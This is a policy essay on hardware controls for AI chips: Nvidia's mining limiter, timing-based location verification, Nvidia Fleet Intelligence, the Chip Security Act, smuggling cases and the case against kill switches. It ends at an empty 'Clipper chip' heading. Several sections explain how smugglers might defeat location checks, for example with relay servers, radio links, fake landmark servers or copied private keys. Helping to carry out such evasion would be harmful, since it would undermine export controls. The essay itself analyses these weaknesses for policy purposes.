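In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed without slowing games. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the restriction. It put a revised limiter on several other cards that May. Miners regained part of the lost speed within months, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. The limiter became unnecessary that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

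Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining shows that a chipmaker can restrict one kind of computation on a mass-market product without disturbing the others. It is weaker evidence that such a restriction can last. The revised limiter partly held for about a year against owners who had physical access to the cards and a financial motive to break it, but it didn't face a state. Nvidia also had an easier target, since Ethereum miners all ran the same published algorithm, while AI developers keep changing their training methods. But the limiter was a commercial measure for consumer cards, and its failure doesn't show that hardware designed from the start to resist its owner would fail too.

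Intel launched its On Demand program with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors in January 2023. The program restricted functions of the chip, such as built-in accelerators, rather than identifying what kind of work the chip was doing. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND cited it as a commercially viable program similar to their own licensing scheme.

Intel On Demand shows that a large chipmaker could put license checks into server processors and offer them to business customers. But those processors still did their ordinary work without the extra license, so the program isn't evidence that customers would accept a chip that becomes almost useless when a government withholds a license.

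### Ansari's maturity ratings

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms are concepts without a clear path to a product. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version is more developed than a secure one.

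| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative users; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud access; export controls; compute licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location by software; chip registers | Remote attestation on existing commercial hardware | Limits on networks outside the chip; broader controls on chip production |
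| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Confidential computing for AI workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Approval of a training run by several parties' keys | Network limits built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

The ratings are Ansari's reading of published work, not the results of hardware tests, and he or she took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. On this scale, the narrower restrictions are no closer to use than an off switch. Operation counters and FlexHEG have the same rating as off switches in the chip, and the fixed set, which depends on network limits built into the chip, has a lower one. Petrie's firmware license is less selective than any of them but would need less new hardware.

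Demand for secure computing could improve the fixed set's prospects. Nvidia has suggested that it will extend its confidential computing from single chips to groups of chips, which will probably require encrypting the fast links between them. O'Gara and colleagues think this encryption could help limit cluster size, although a regulator would still need to control the keys.

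## The case for verifying where chips are

A secure operation counter, a fixed set or a FlexHEG unit would need hardware that no AI chip yet contains. Checking a chip's location requires much less, because the chip only has to answer a message. Ansari rates software for this as near-term. Supporters argue that location checks would address the most common form of evasion, in which a front company buys chips legally and moves them to a forbidden country. The checks would also avoid the main objection to an off switch, since they give nobody the power to stop a chip.

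In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, said that US officials rarely inspect exported chips in person, and that checking locations remotely could let them allow more sales to countries they only partly trust. Burga distinguished this from geofencing, which slows or stops a chip outside an approved area. Whoever controls a shutdown function might misuse it, and an outsider might gain access to it, but in his view verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface".

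### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor tool for this job. Satellite signals don't reliably reach machines inside a data center, and they are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Cell towers, Wi-Fi networks and internet addresses are also easy to imitate. The study therefore recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply:

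1. A regulator or chipmaker sets up a trusted "landmark" server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
5. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

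Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in ordinary optical fiber is about a third slower, so if the signal is known to travel by fiber, the limit falls to 1,000 km. China's nearest coast, on the island of Hainan, is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so under either limit the chip isn't in China. The delay doesn't reveal where within that distance the chip is, so it could as easily be in Singapore as in Malaysia.

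Real replies take longer than this calculation assumes, because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign, so the chip looks farther away than it is. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit or 100 km to the fiber limit.

An owner can delay a reply on purpose, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Kuala Lumpur is about 3,750 km from Shanghai, so a round trip takes 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a smuggler put a computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shanghai, the computer would have to forward each nonce to Shanghai and wait for the signature, because it doesn't have the chip's private key. It couldn't collect signatures in advance, because each nonce is new.

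The proof therefore depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the computer in Kuala Lumpur had a copy of the key, it could answer the server without the chip, and the server would accurately measure the distance to that computer rather than to the chip.

### Fiber speed or vacuum speed

The choice between the two speeds matters. IAPS illustrated its method with published delays between data centers, rather than tests on AI chips, using a hypothetical landmark in Osaka and a chip that should be in Tokyo. The table adds the actual distances and the vacuum limits.

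| Location of the chip | One-way delay to Osaka | Actual distance | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | about 400 km | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | about 1,360 km | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At fiber speed, the check works as intended. The chip in Tokyo passes because it cannot be in China, and the chip in Shanghai fails because its limit of 4,848 km doesn't rule China out. At vacuum speed, the chip in Tokyo also fails, even though it isn't in China, because its limit of 1,400 km just reaches Shanghai.

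The fiber limit is tighter, but a determined smuggler could break it. A direct radio or laser link from Shanghai to Osaka would carry the reply in about 4.5 milliseconds, and a server that calculates distance at fiber speed would place the chip within 910 km. IAPS thought such a link would take a great deal of effort and might not work, since each conversion between cable and radio adds delay. A leased private fiber line is much easier to get. It avoids congestion and detours, but light travels no faster in it than in other fiber, so a reply from Shanghai would still need at least 6.8 milliseconds and the chip could not pass as one in Tokyo.

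A chip cannot be farther away than the vacuum limit, the distance light could travel in a vacuum in half the round-trip time. But after trying this limit on real delays, IAPS expected that it might fail to clear more than half of correctly located chips. Using a landmark server closer to the chip fixes much of this problem. If a server in Tokyo measures a round trip of 2 milliseconds, even the vacuum limit is only 300 km. The regulator can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out a distant location.

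Some routes are so slow that the test is useless without a nearby server. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fiber speed, a 356-millisecond round trip only limits the distance to 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

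### How precise the method is

Showing that a chip is outside China is easier than locating it. To locate it, a regulator can draw a circle around each of several landmarks, based on signal travel times, and look where the circles overlap. Software can narrow the area further by learning how long signals usually take on each route. IAPS put the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km, and cited one algorithm with a median error below 10 km when landmarks were plentiful and well placed.

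A precision of 50 miles, or about 80 km, would be enough to tell most neighboring countries apart. A chip's reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip spends signing, to prove that it is that close to a landmark, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. The landmark would therefore have to be in or near the same city as the chip. Estimates based on typical delays can reach that precision with more distant servers, but they lack the firm limit on distance that signal speed provides.

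They are also easier to manipulate. IAPS cited an experiment by other researchers in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. In another, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the result by about 700 km. Private fiber lines are also a problem because the software is designed for ordinary internet delays. IAPS gave the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, and moved about 100 km to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Its owner would need only a small change in timing to make either city plausible.

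For these reasons, IAPS recommended starting with a narrower check of whether a chip is outside the restricted countries. Delaying the chip's reply doesn't help a smuggler pass this check, because the regulator can treat any reply that is too slow as a failure.

### Cost and demonstrations

IAPS estimated that a system for answering the narrower question would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It thought several dozen landmark servers would be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. At those prices, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years.

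The estimate depends heavily on the number and price of the servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers a year at about $25,000 each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. TRT World reported that US prosecutors accused smuggling rings of trying to divert $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, which is more than ten times the top of that range. So the claim that the method is cheap still holds, although the $1 million figure may be too low.

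The chips probably need no new parts. IAPS noted that Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips already have security modules that could sign the replies after a firmware update. Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s that used existing Google cloud servers as landmarks. The report did not give the number of chips or the size of the error, so the demonstration supports the claim that an H100 can take part in such a test but provides little evidence about precision or about performance across thousands of machines.

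In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own software for estimating a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling*, which cited Reuters, the estimates were about as precise as those of ordinary internet geolocation services. That may be precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, though less reliably near a border.

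### GPU fingerprinting

Better timing doesn't help if an owner can extract a chip's private key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposed recognizing the chip by its hardware instead. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor Nvidia sells as an AI chip.) The idea is that chips of the same model differ slightly, and measuring those differences can identify an individual chip. This fingerprint would be harder for a smuggler to copy to another machine than a private key, which is just a number.

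Tee and Happel built a proof of concept that re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but if the method confused one chip in a thousand, a small test would probably miss the problem, while a regulator checking 100,000 chips would get about 100 wrong answers. Aging and temperature changes might also alter a fingerprint. And a fingerprint would have to be hard to simulate, or a smuggler could replace the stolen key with a program that imitates the chip.

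### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to location verification in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program collects data on how busy the chips are, their power use and temperature, memory and network problems, and software versions. It sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer can see it on a dashboard. The program can only read data. When Nvidia announced the service, it stressed that its GPUs have no kill switches.

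Fleet Intelligence also checks the chips' integrity by attestation, daily or on demand. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. H100 customers get the monitoring without the signed proof, although the H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware could supply it.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which can be data centers, states or countries. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator creates these zones and assigns each machine to one, and a newly installed machine appears as "Unassigned". A zone is therefore a label, and an operator who moved a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai could leave it unchanged. Nvidia may also run the timing check that it demonstrated in 2025, but neither the guide nor Nvidia's technical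 introduction to the service describes one.

At first, the main weakness of Nvidia's monitoring software was that operators could decline to use it. For that reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it could do much against smuggling. Operators who join can also leave, with a command given in the agent's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, that deletes the machine's credentials and stops its reports.

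Nvidia began to change this in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Neoclouds would use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites itself.

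TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's announcement gave neither a starting date nor the method for verifying locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties.

Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, roughly the number in one very large training cluster and fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" Nvidia runs in its own cloud. The figure counts chips that report, and the operators most likely to divert chips had the least reason to sign up while the service was voluntary.

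A requirement could get some of them to comply, because they need Nvidia's goodwill to buy more chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with customers in Malaysia, as saying his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. A shell company that plans to disappear after one large purchase doesn't have this reason to cooperate.

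### Isolated data centers and silent chips

Location checks work badly for the isolated data centers that offline licensing can accommodate. An owner can bring in a license on a memory stick, but a location check needs a live connection because the reply has to arrive within 10 milliseconds. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode that saves its readings to a file, which could help with an inventory but doesn't prove where the machines were.

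For such sites, a regulator could instead send an inspector with a trusted server to connect directly to the chips, keeping both off the internet. If the chips replied within a tenth of a millisecond, they would have to be within 15 km, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The inspector could also look at the racks. The owner would have to allow an outside device onto a network built to exclude such devices.

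Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about another approach. His company's technology lets neighboring systems monitor one another and detect when one is removed. This reveals less than a landmark does, because it shows that the machines are together but not where they are. A smuggler could defeat it by moving them all at once, as happened with the 2,400 chips that went from Malaysia to China.

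Timing checks would have caught that move whether or not the new owner kept the chips online. Chips still connected to the internet would have responded to a landmark in Malaysia too slowly to be near it, and disconnected chips would have stopped responding. IAPS counts silence as suspicious behavior that a regulator should investigate, and the regulator could use a registry of chips and their buyers to find out whom to ask.

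A missed check is weak evidence that any single chip was smuggled, because chips fail, owners put them in storage and networks break. If a regulator monitored a million chips and 1 percent missed a monthly check for innocent reasons, 10,000 chips would be silent, more than four times the number in the Malaysian shipment. The shipment would still stand out if the regulator sorted the results by buyer, since one company's chips would all have gone silent in the same month. A smuggler who spread the purchase over dozens of companies, or diverted a few chips from each of many honest-looking data centers, would be harder to notice.

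Even when location checks clearly show that chips have stopped responding, they don't show where the chips went. The seller can refuse to sell the buyer more chips, and prosecutors can pursue the people involved if they can still be found, but the missing chips keep running. IAPS suggested combining location checks with licenses or with a region lock that disables a chip when it cannot verify where it is. Either would stop the missing chips, but would also bring back the power to disable chips, which supporters of location checks wanted to avoid.

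A region lock also requires the chip itself to check whether it is in the right place, which creates a problem that a landmark's check avoids. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, told Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data center could set up fake landmark servers a few milliseconds away. The landmarks would therefore have to sign their messages too, and the chip would have to check those signatures before it started.

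### Location and use

A location check detects diversion only after it has happened. An automated check could run every day, but the largest clusters might still finish a forbidden training run before investigators could act. The 2,400 chips from Malaysia are less dangerous, because in 30 days they could do only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. When smuggling is on that scale, a warning that comes after a week still leaves time to stop further shipments, and it may deter resellers who expect to stay in business.

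The check also doesn't show what a chip is doing or who is using it. If an agreement forbade training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a company could carry one out in an approved data center in Malaysia and every chip would still pass. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any, and the US Department of Commerce issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026 to deal with this.

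IAPS suggested that a regulator who knew the positions of many chips might find training runs by noticing a large undeclared cluster. This would require positions accurate to within several kilometers. That is near the best accuracy IAPS found for any timing method, and far more precise than the test for whether a chip is in China. It would also work only while the chips kept responding to location checks. Finding a cluster would show the regulator that someone had gathered enough chips in one place for a forbidden run, but it would take an inspection, a meter or the owner's records to learn whether the chips were training one large model or serving thousands of customers.

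## Why US lawmakers chose tracking over disablement

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters that he planned a bill to both track exported AI chips and disable unlicensed ones. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. His bill would direct regulators to write rules for verifying that chips were where their export licenses allowed and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that the Commerce Department would have six months to write the rules.

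The Chip Security Act, which reached Congress that month and which Foster co-sponsors, covers only tracking, most likely for practical reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren, another supporter, said in December 2026 that she wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Tracking is enough for that aim and may need only a software update, whereas a lock that resists tampering by the chip's owner would probably need new hardware. Tracking also avoids giving Washington the power to stop a customer's chips, which Nvidia has warned against.

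### From a separate bill to the defense package

Industry groups opposed even the narrower bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer. The Trump administration was more open to tracking. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official as saying there was discussion of software or hardware changes that would make chips easier to track.

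The House committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) noted that its deadlines were longer than the original's and suspected industry pressure. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but quotes the bill.

On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defense bill every year for half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. By November, the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

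One chamber had included the Act in its version of the defense package, but the final version could still leave it out. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed another chip bill from the package. This time the Act got further. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Eastland's sources said that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and that negotiators had made only minimal changes. They expected the combined text, which Congress still had to pass, within days.

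### The smuggling cases

Prosecutors in several countries have described large-scale chip smuggling that export paperwork failed to prevent. Singapore charged three men with deceiving Dell and Super Micro about the destination of servers, in a $390 million case that Reuters reported in March 2025. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* counted roughly six American cases. One involved $160 million of chips whose labels the smugglers had allegedly removed. In another, prosecutors charged Super Micro employees with sending $510 million of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. In August 2026, Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

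These four cases total about $1.1 billion. At about $540,000 per eight-chip server, the price implied by the Taiwanese figures, that would buy about 16,000 chips. A single cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 71 days at full speed, or about six months at 40 percent of that speed. But the cases involve different buyers, and the authorities stopped some of the shipments, so these cases don't show that any one Chinese data center has 16,000 chips.

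The total also doesn't measure smuggling as a whole, because it leaves out every shipment that investigators missed. GZERO Media reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had openly bought restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the market is larger than the prosecutions cover. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity that China already had. Even if that is true, the smuggled chips could still be enough for a dangerous training run. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

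The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore. In 2023 it named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as an important partner and joined Nvidia's cloud partner program, which gave it priority access to new chips. Megaspeed allegedly bought servers that ended up at a company in Shanghai, and Nvidia later put it on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department's inquiry had passed to the Justice Department and that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. Megaspeed said it was cooperating and that it complied with export laws.

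If servers did go to Shanghai, a location check could have detected the move, but it would not have revealed a Chinese company renting servers in Southeast Asia.

### What the Act would require

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the Act as it stood in June, though the negotiated version may differ. The June text covers data-center AI chips already under US export controls, and the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and products not designed or marketed for data centers. The duty falls on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and not on those that only manufacture them, such as TSMC.

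Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The text accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them, or from another organization the department considers reliable;
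- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept certifications from a large American cloud company but require timed signals from an unknown reseller in Malaysia. A chip could therefore comply without reporting its location.

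Rehman objected that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers, and according to GZERO Media, prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. To deal with that kind of fraud, an audit would have to check each chip's signed identity with little warning.

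The June text would give the department these deadlines:

| Time after the Act becomes law | Step | Date if the president signs on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 30 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Draft rules | 28 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rules, with mechanisms required on exports | 1 January 2028 |
| 2 years | Report on improvements, repeated annually for three years | 1 January 2029 |

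The department could take another two years to require an improvement, so the first upgrade might not come until 2031. Rehman complained that some of these periods are longer than powerful AI may take to arrive. But the periods are maximums, so the department could move faster.

A small change of wording in the June text gives the department more freedom. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. If officials recommended nothing stronger than audits, the rules would not have to go further. Both versions limit the first rules to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

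### Reports of diversion

A December Reuters explainer, published in The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, described the Act as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Huizenga's version is weaker, because the final rules "may include" such a duty and the department could therefore leave it out.

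If the department did include it, companies would report any evidence of tampering and any case in which the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when a chip stopped responding. The text allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, so that officials do not receive too many reports about broken cables and failed machines.

The department could also keep a record of exported chips, with their locations and current users, and require sellers and other companies in the supply chain to provide this information. A violation of the Act would count as a violation of existing export-control law and carry the same penalties.

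Two other provisions address fears of lost sales. The department would have to consider whether chips with good security mechanisms could be exported to more countries, much as CNAS had proposed. It could also waive the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left existing powers unable to deal with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

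### The clause on kill switches

The June text still contains the clause on kill switches, under which nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same list rules out any duty to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, and exempts chips in the United States.

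Read strictly, the clause means only that the Act doesn't oblige the department to require an off switch. It doesn't expressly forbid the department from requiring one, or a chipmaker from building one. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, has defended the Act by saying it explicitly forbids backdoors. The June wording is less absolute, although a court might still read it as a sign that Congress wanted no off switch.

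The Act's later reviews must cover ways to prevent tampering and may cover any other method of preventing unauthorized use. Hardware licensing would qualify, so the Act could lead to an official study of disablement.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Act's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, however, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

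Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. He is also promoting the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with Nvidia's actions. The company confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could show which country chips were in, and later said it would require neoclouds abroad to use it.

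The two statements may also be about different things. Nvidia might be able to add timed signals to its own chips even if smaller members of the association would struggle to. "Feasible" could also mean either that a chip can respond to a signal, or that the system would work reliably across millions of chips and resist a determined smuggler. Foster's account mainly concerns whether Nvidia could build the system. The published demonstrations are too small to show how well it would work.

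Infeasibility is a weak objection to the Act as a whole because the Act also accepts audits and certifications. Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections. Only timed signals remain in dispute, and Commerce could begin without them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals would cost the least of the options it compared, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. This is plausible because the same landmark servers can check 1,000 chips or 100,000, while inspectors must visit each new data center. MIT Technology Review also considered signals the hardest option to evade. If both judgments are right, the main reasons to prefer audits are privacy, isolated data centers and the industry's resistance.

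### Foster's plan for a license to operate

A smuggled chip would keep running even if the Act's location checks worked perfectly. In 2027, Foster plans to revive the part of his original proposal that the Act left out. His new bill would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its license before going online.

The power this gave the government would depend on how long a license lasted. A chip that needed only one license in its lifetime could be smuggled after it was licensed and keep working. The government could stop it later only if licenses expired, as in Petrie's design.

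Foster's 2025 proposal tied the lock to export controls, so a chip legally sold to a data center in Malaysia would have started normally whatever its owner trained on it. To stop an unauthorized training run, the government would also need the power to refuse a license based on how the owner used the chip.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster's party will control both chambers from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That should make a hearing easier to get. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, the president can veto them, and in November the administration had not endorsed even the milder tracking requirement.

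### Export controls and limits on training

The Chip Security Act is an export-control law, so it deals with where a chip is rather than what it does. An American company could carry out a forbidden training run in an approved data center abroad, or in the United States, where the Act would not apply.

Other measures come closer to regulating use, but they depend on the user's nationality. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export rules. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. At full speed, those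 chips would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers using far less computing than a frontier training run needs, but it places no similar limit on American customers using the same data center.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act is aimed more closely at training. It would treat remote access to American-controlled chips as an export, but as designed it would cover only clusters that are rented to a single customer and large enough for frontier training. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. As of mid-November the Senate had not voted on it and the defense bill did not include it, according to a note in Schneider, Patel and Nanos's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*. The Senate version names "foreign persons of concern", which lawyers generally take to mean China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and companies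 tied to them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia now supports legislation to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access.

Schneider and his co-hosts also discussed an argument for letting Chinese companies keep renting chips. A cloud company owns the machines and can cut off a customer at once, which gives it a kill switch that needs no new hardware. If renting were banned, the cloud company would lose that control over any customer who found chips elsewhere.

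## The case against building off switches

An off switch in the chip would let a regulator stop machines that other people have bought and may rely on, whereas a cloud company that cuts off a customer stops only machines it owns. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement on its website. It called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw the owner could not control. It compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

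### A target for attackers

Security engineers usually layer several protections so that no single failure can bring down a system. A switch that works on every chip creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gains control of it can stop them all. Nvidia's statement lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar among the equipment that contains its processors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that criticized the Chip Security Act in 2025, warned that people could die if critical systems had no backup when their chips stopped. It added that old chips could keep a flaw in the mechanism long after the rules had changed.

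Nvidia's list includes game consoles and casino machines, but the proposed licensing schemes are meant for AI chips in data centers, so the processor inside a CT scanner would need no license. A hospital that sends its scans to a rented data center for analysis would still lose that service if the chips there stopped, and so would a bank that uses a rented data center to screen payments.

The argument against off switches is older than the debate about AI chips. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), applied it to smart electricity meters, which let a supplier cut off customers who don't pay. They described an attacker who takes over the control center, switches off tens of millions of meters and changes their cryptographic keys so that the supplier cannot switch them back on. Some homes would have no power for weeks, and replacing the meters would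 take years. A faulty software update could do similar damage, and technicians could not repair 8 million meters in a few hours, as they can 100 broken routers.

Offline licensing has no shutdown command for an attacker to send. Someone who stole the issuer's private key could sign unlimited licenses, which would defeat the restriction but keep every chip running. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to prevent renewals until the existing licenses expired, for example by destroying the issuer's keys or blocking its servers.

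Suppose every chip has a 6.8-day license and no spare, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. An outage at the issuer stops about 15 percent of the chips each day, so a two-day outage stops 29 percent. With one-day licenses, the same outage stops all of them. Petrie's chips also need a new license after every restart, so if a data center lost power while the issuer was offline, its chips could stay idle even after the power came back.

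A documented license check doesn't require remote access to the chip, but it makes the owner depend on the issuer for as long as the chip is in use.

An attacker could also exploit the chip's software. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compared these mechanisms to the copy protection on films and games. He warned that one programming flaw in the license check might be exploitable on every chip, and that a fix would be hard to deliver to chips in an adversary's hands. He was concerned about owners evading the limits, but an intruder in a data center might use the same flaw to disable the chips there. A thief with Nvidia's firmware signing key could already disable chips today.

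Anderson and Fuloria suggested several protections for meters, including a limit on how many an operator can take over in a day and a small reserve that the customer can release by pressing a button. A chip could have a reserve too. If it ran at 10 percent of normal speed for ten days after its license expired, a hospital could keep its most urgent work going. The same reserve would give a forbidden run on 100,000 H100s the equivalent of one day at full speed, or about 9 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favors graded limits, because a complete shutdown disrupts other work on the same system and not every threat requires one.

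### The Clipper chip

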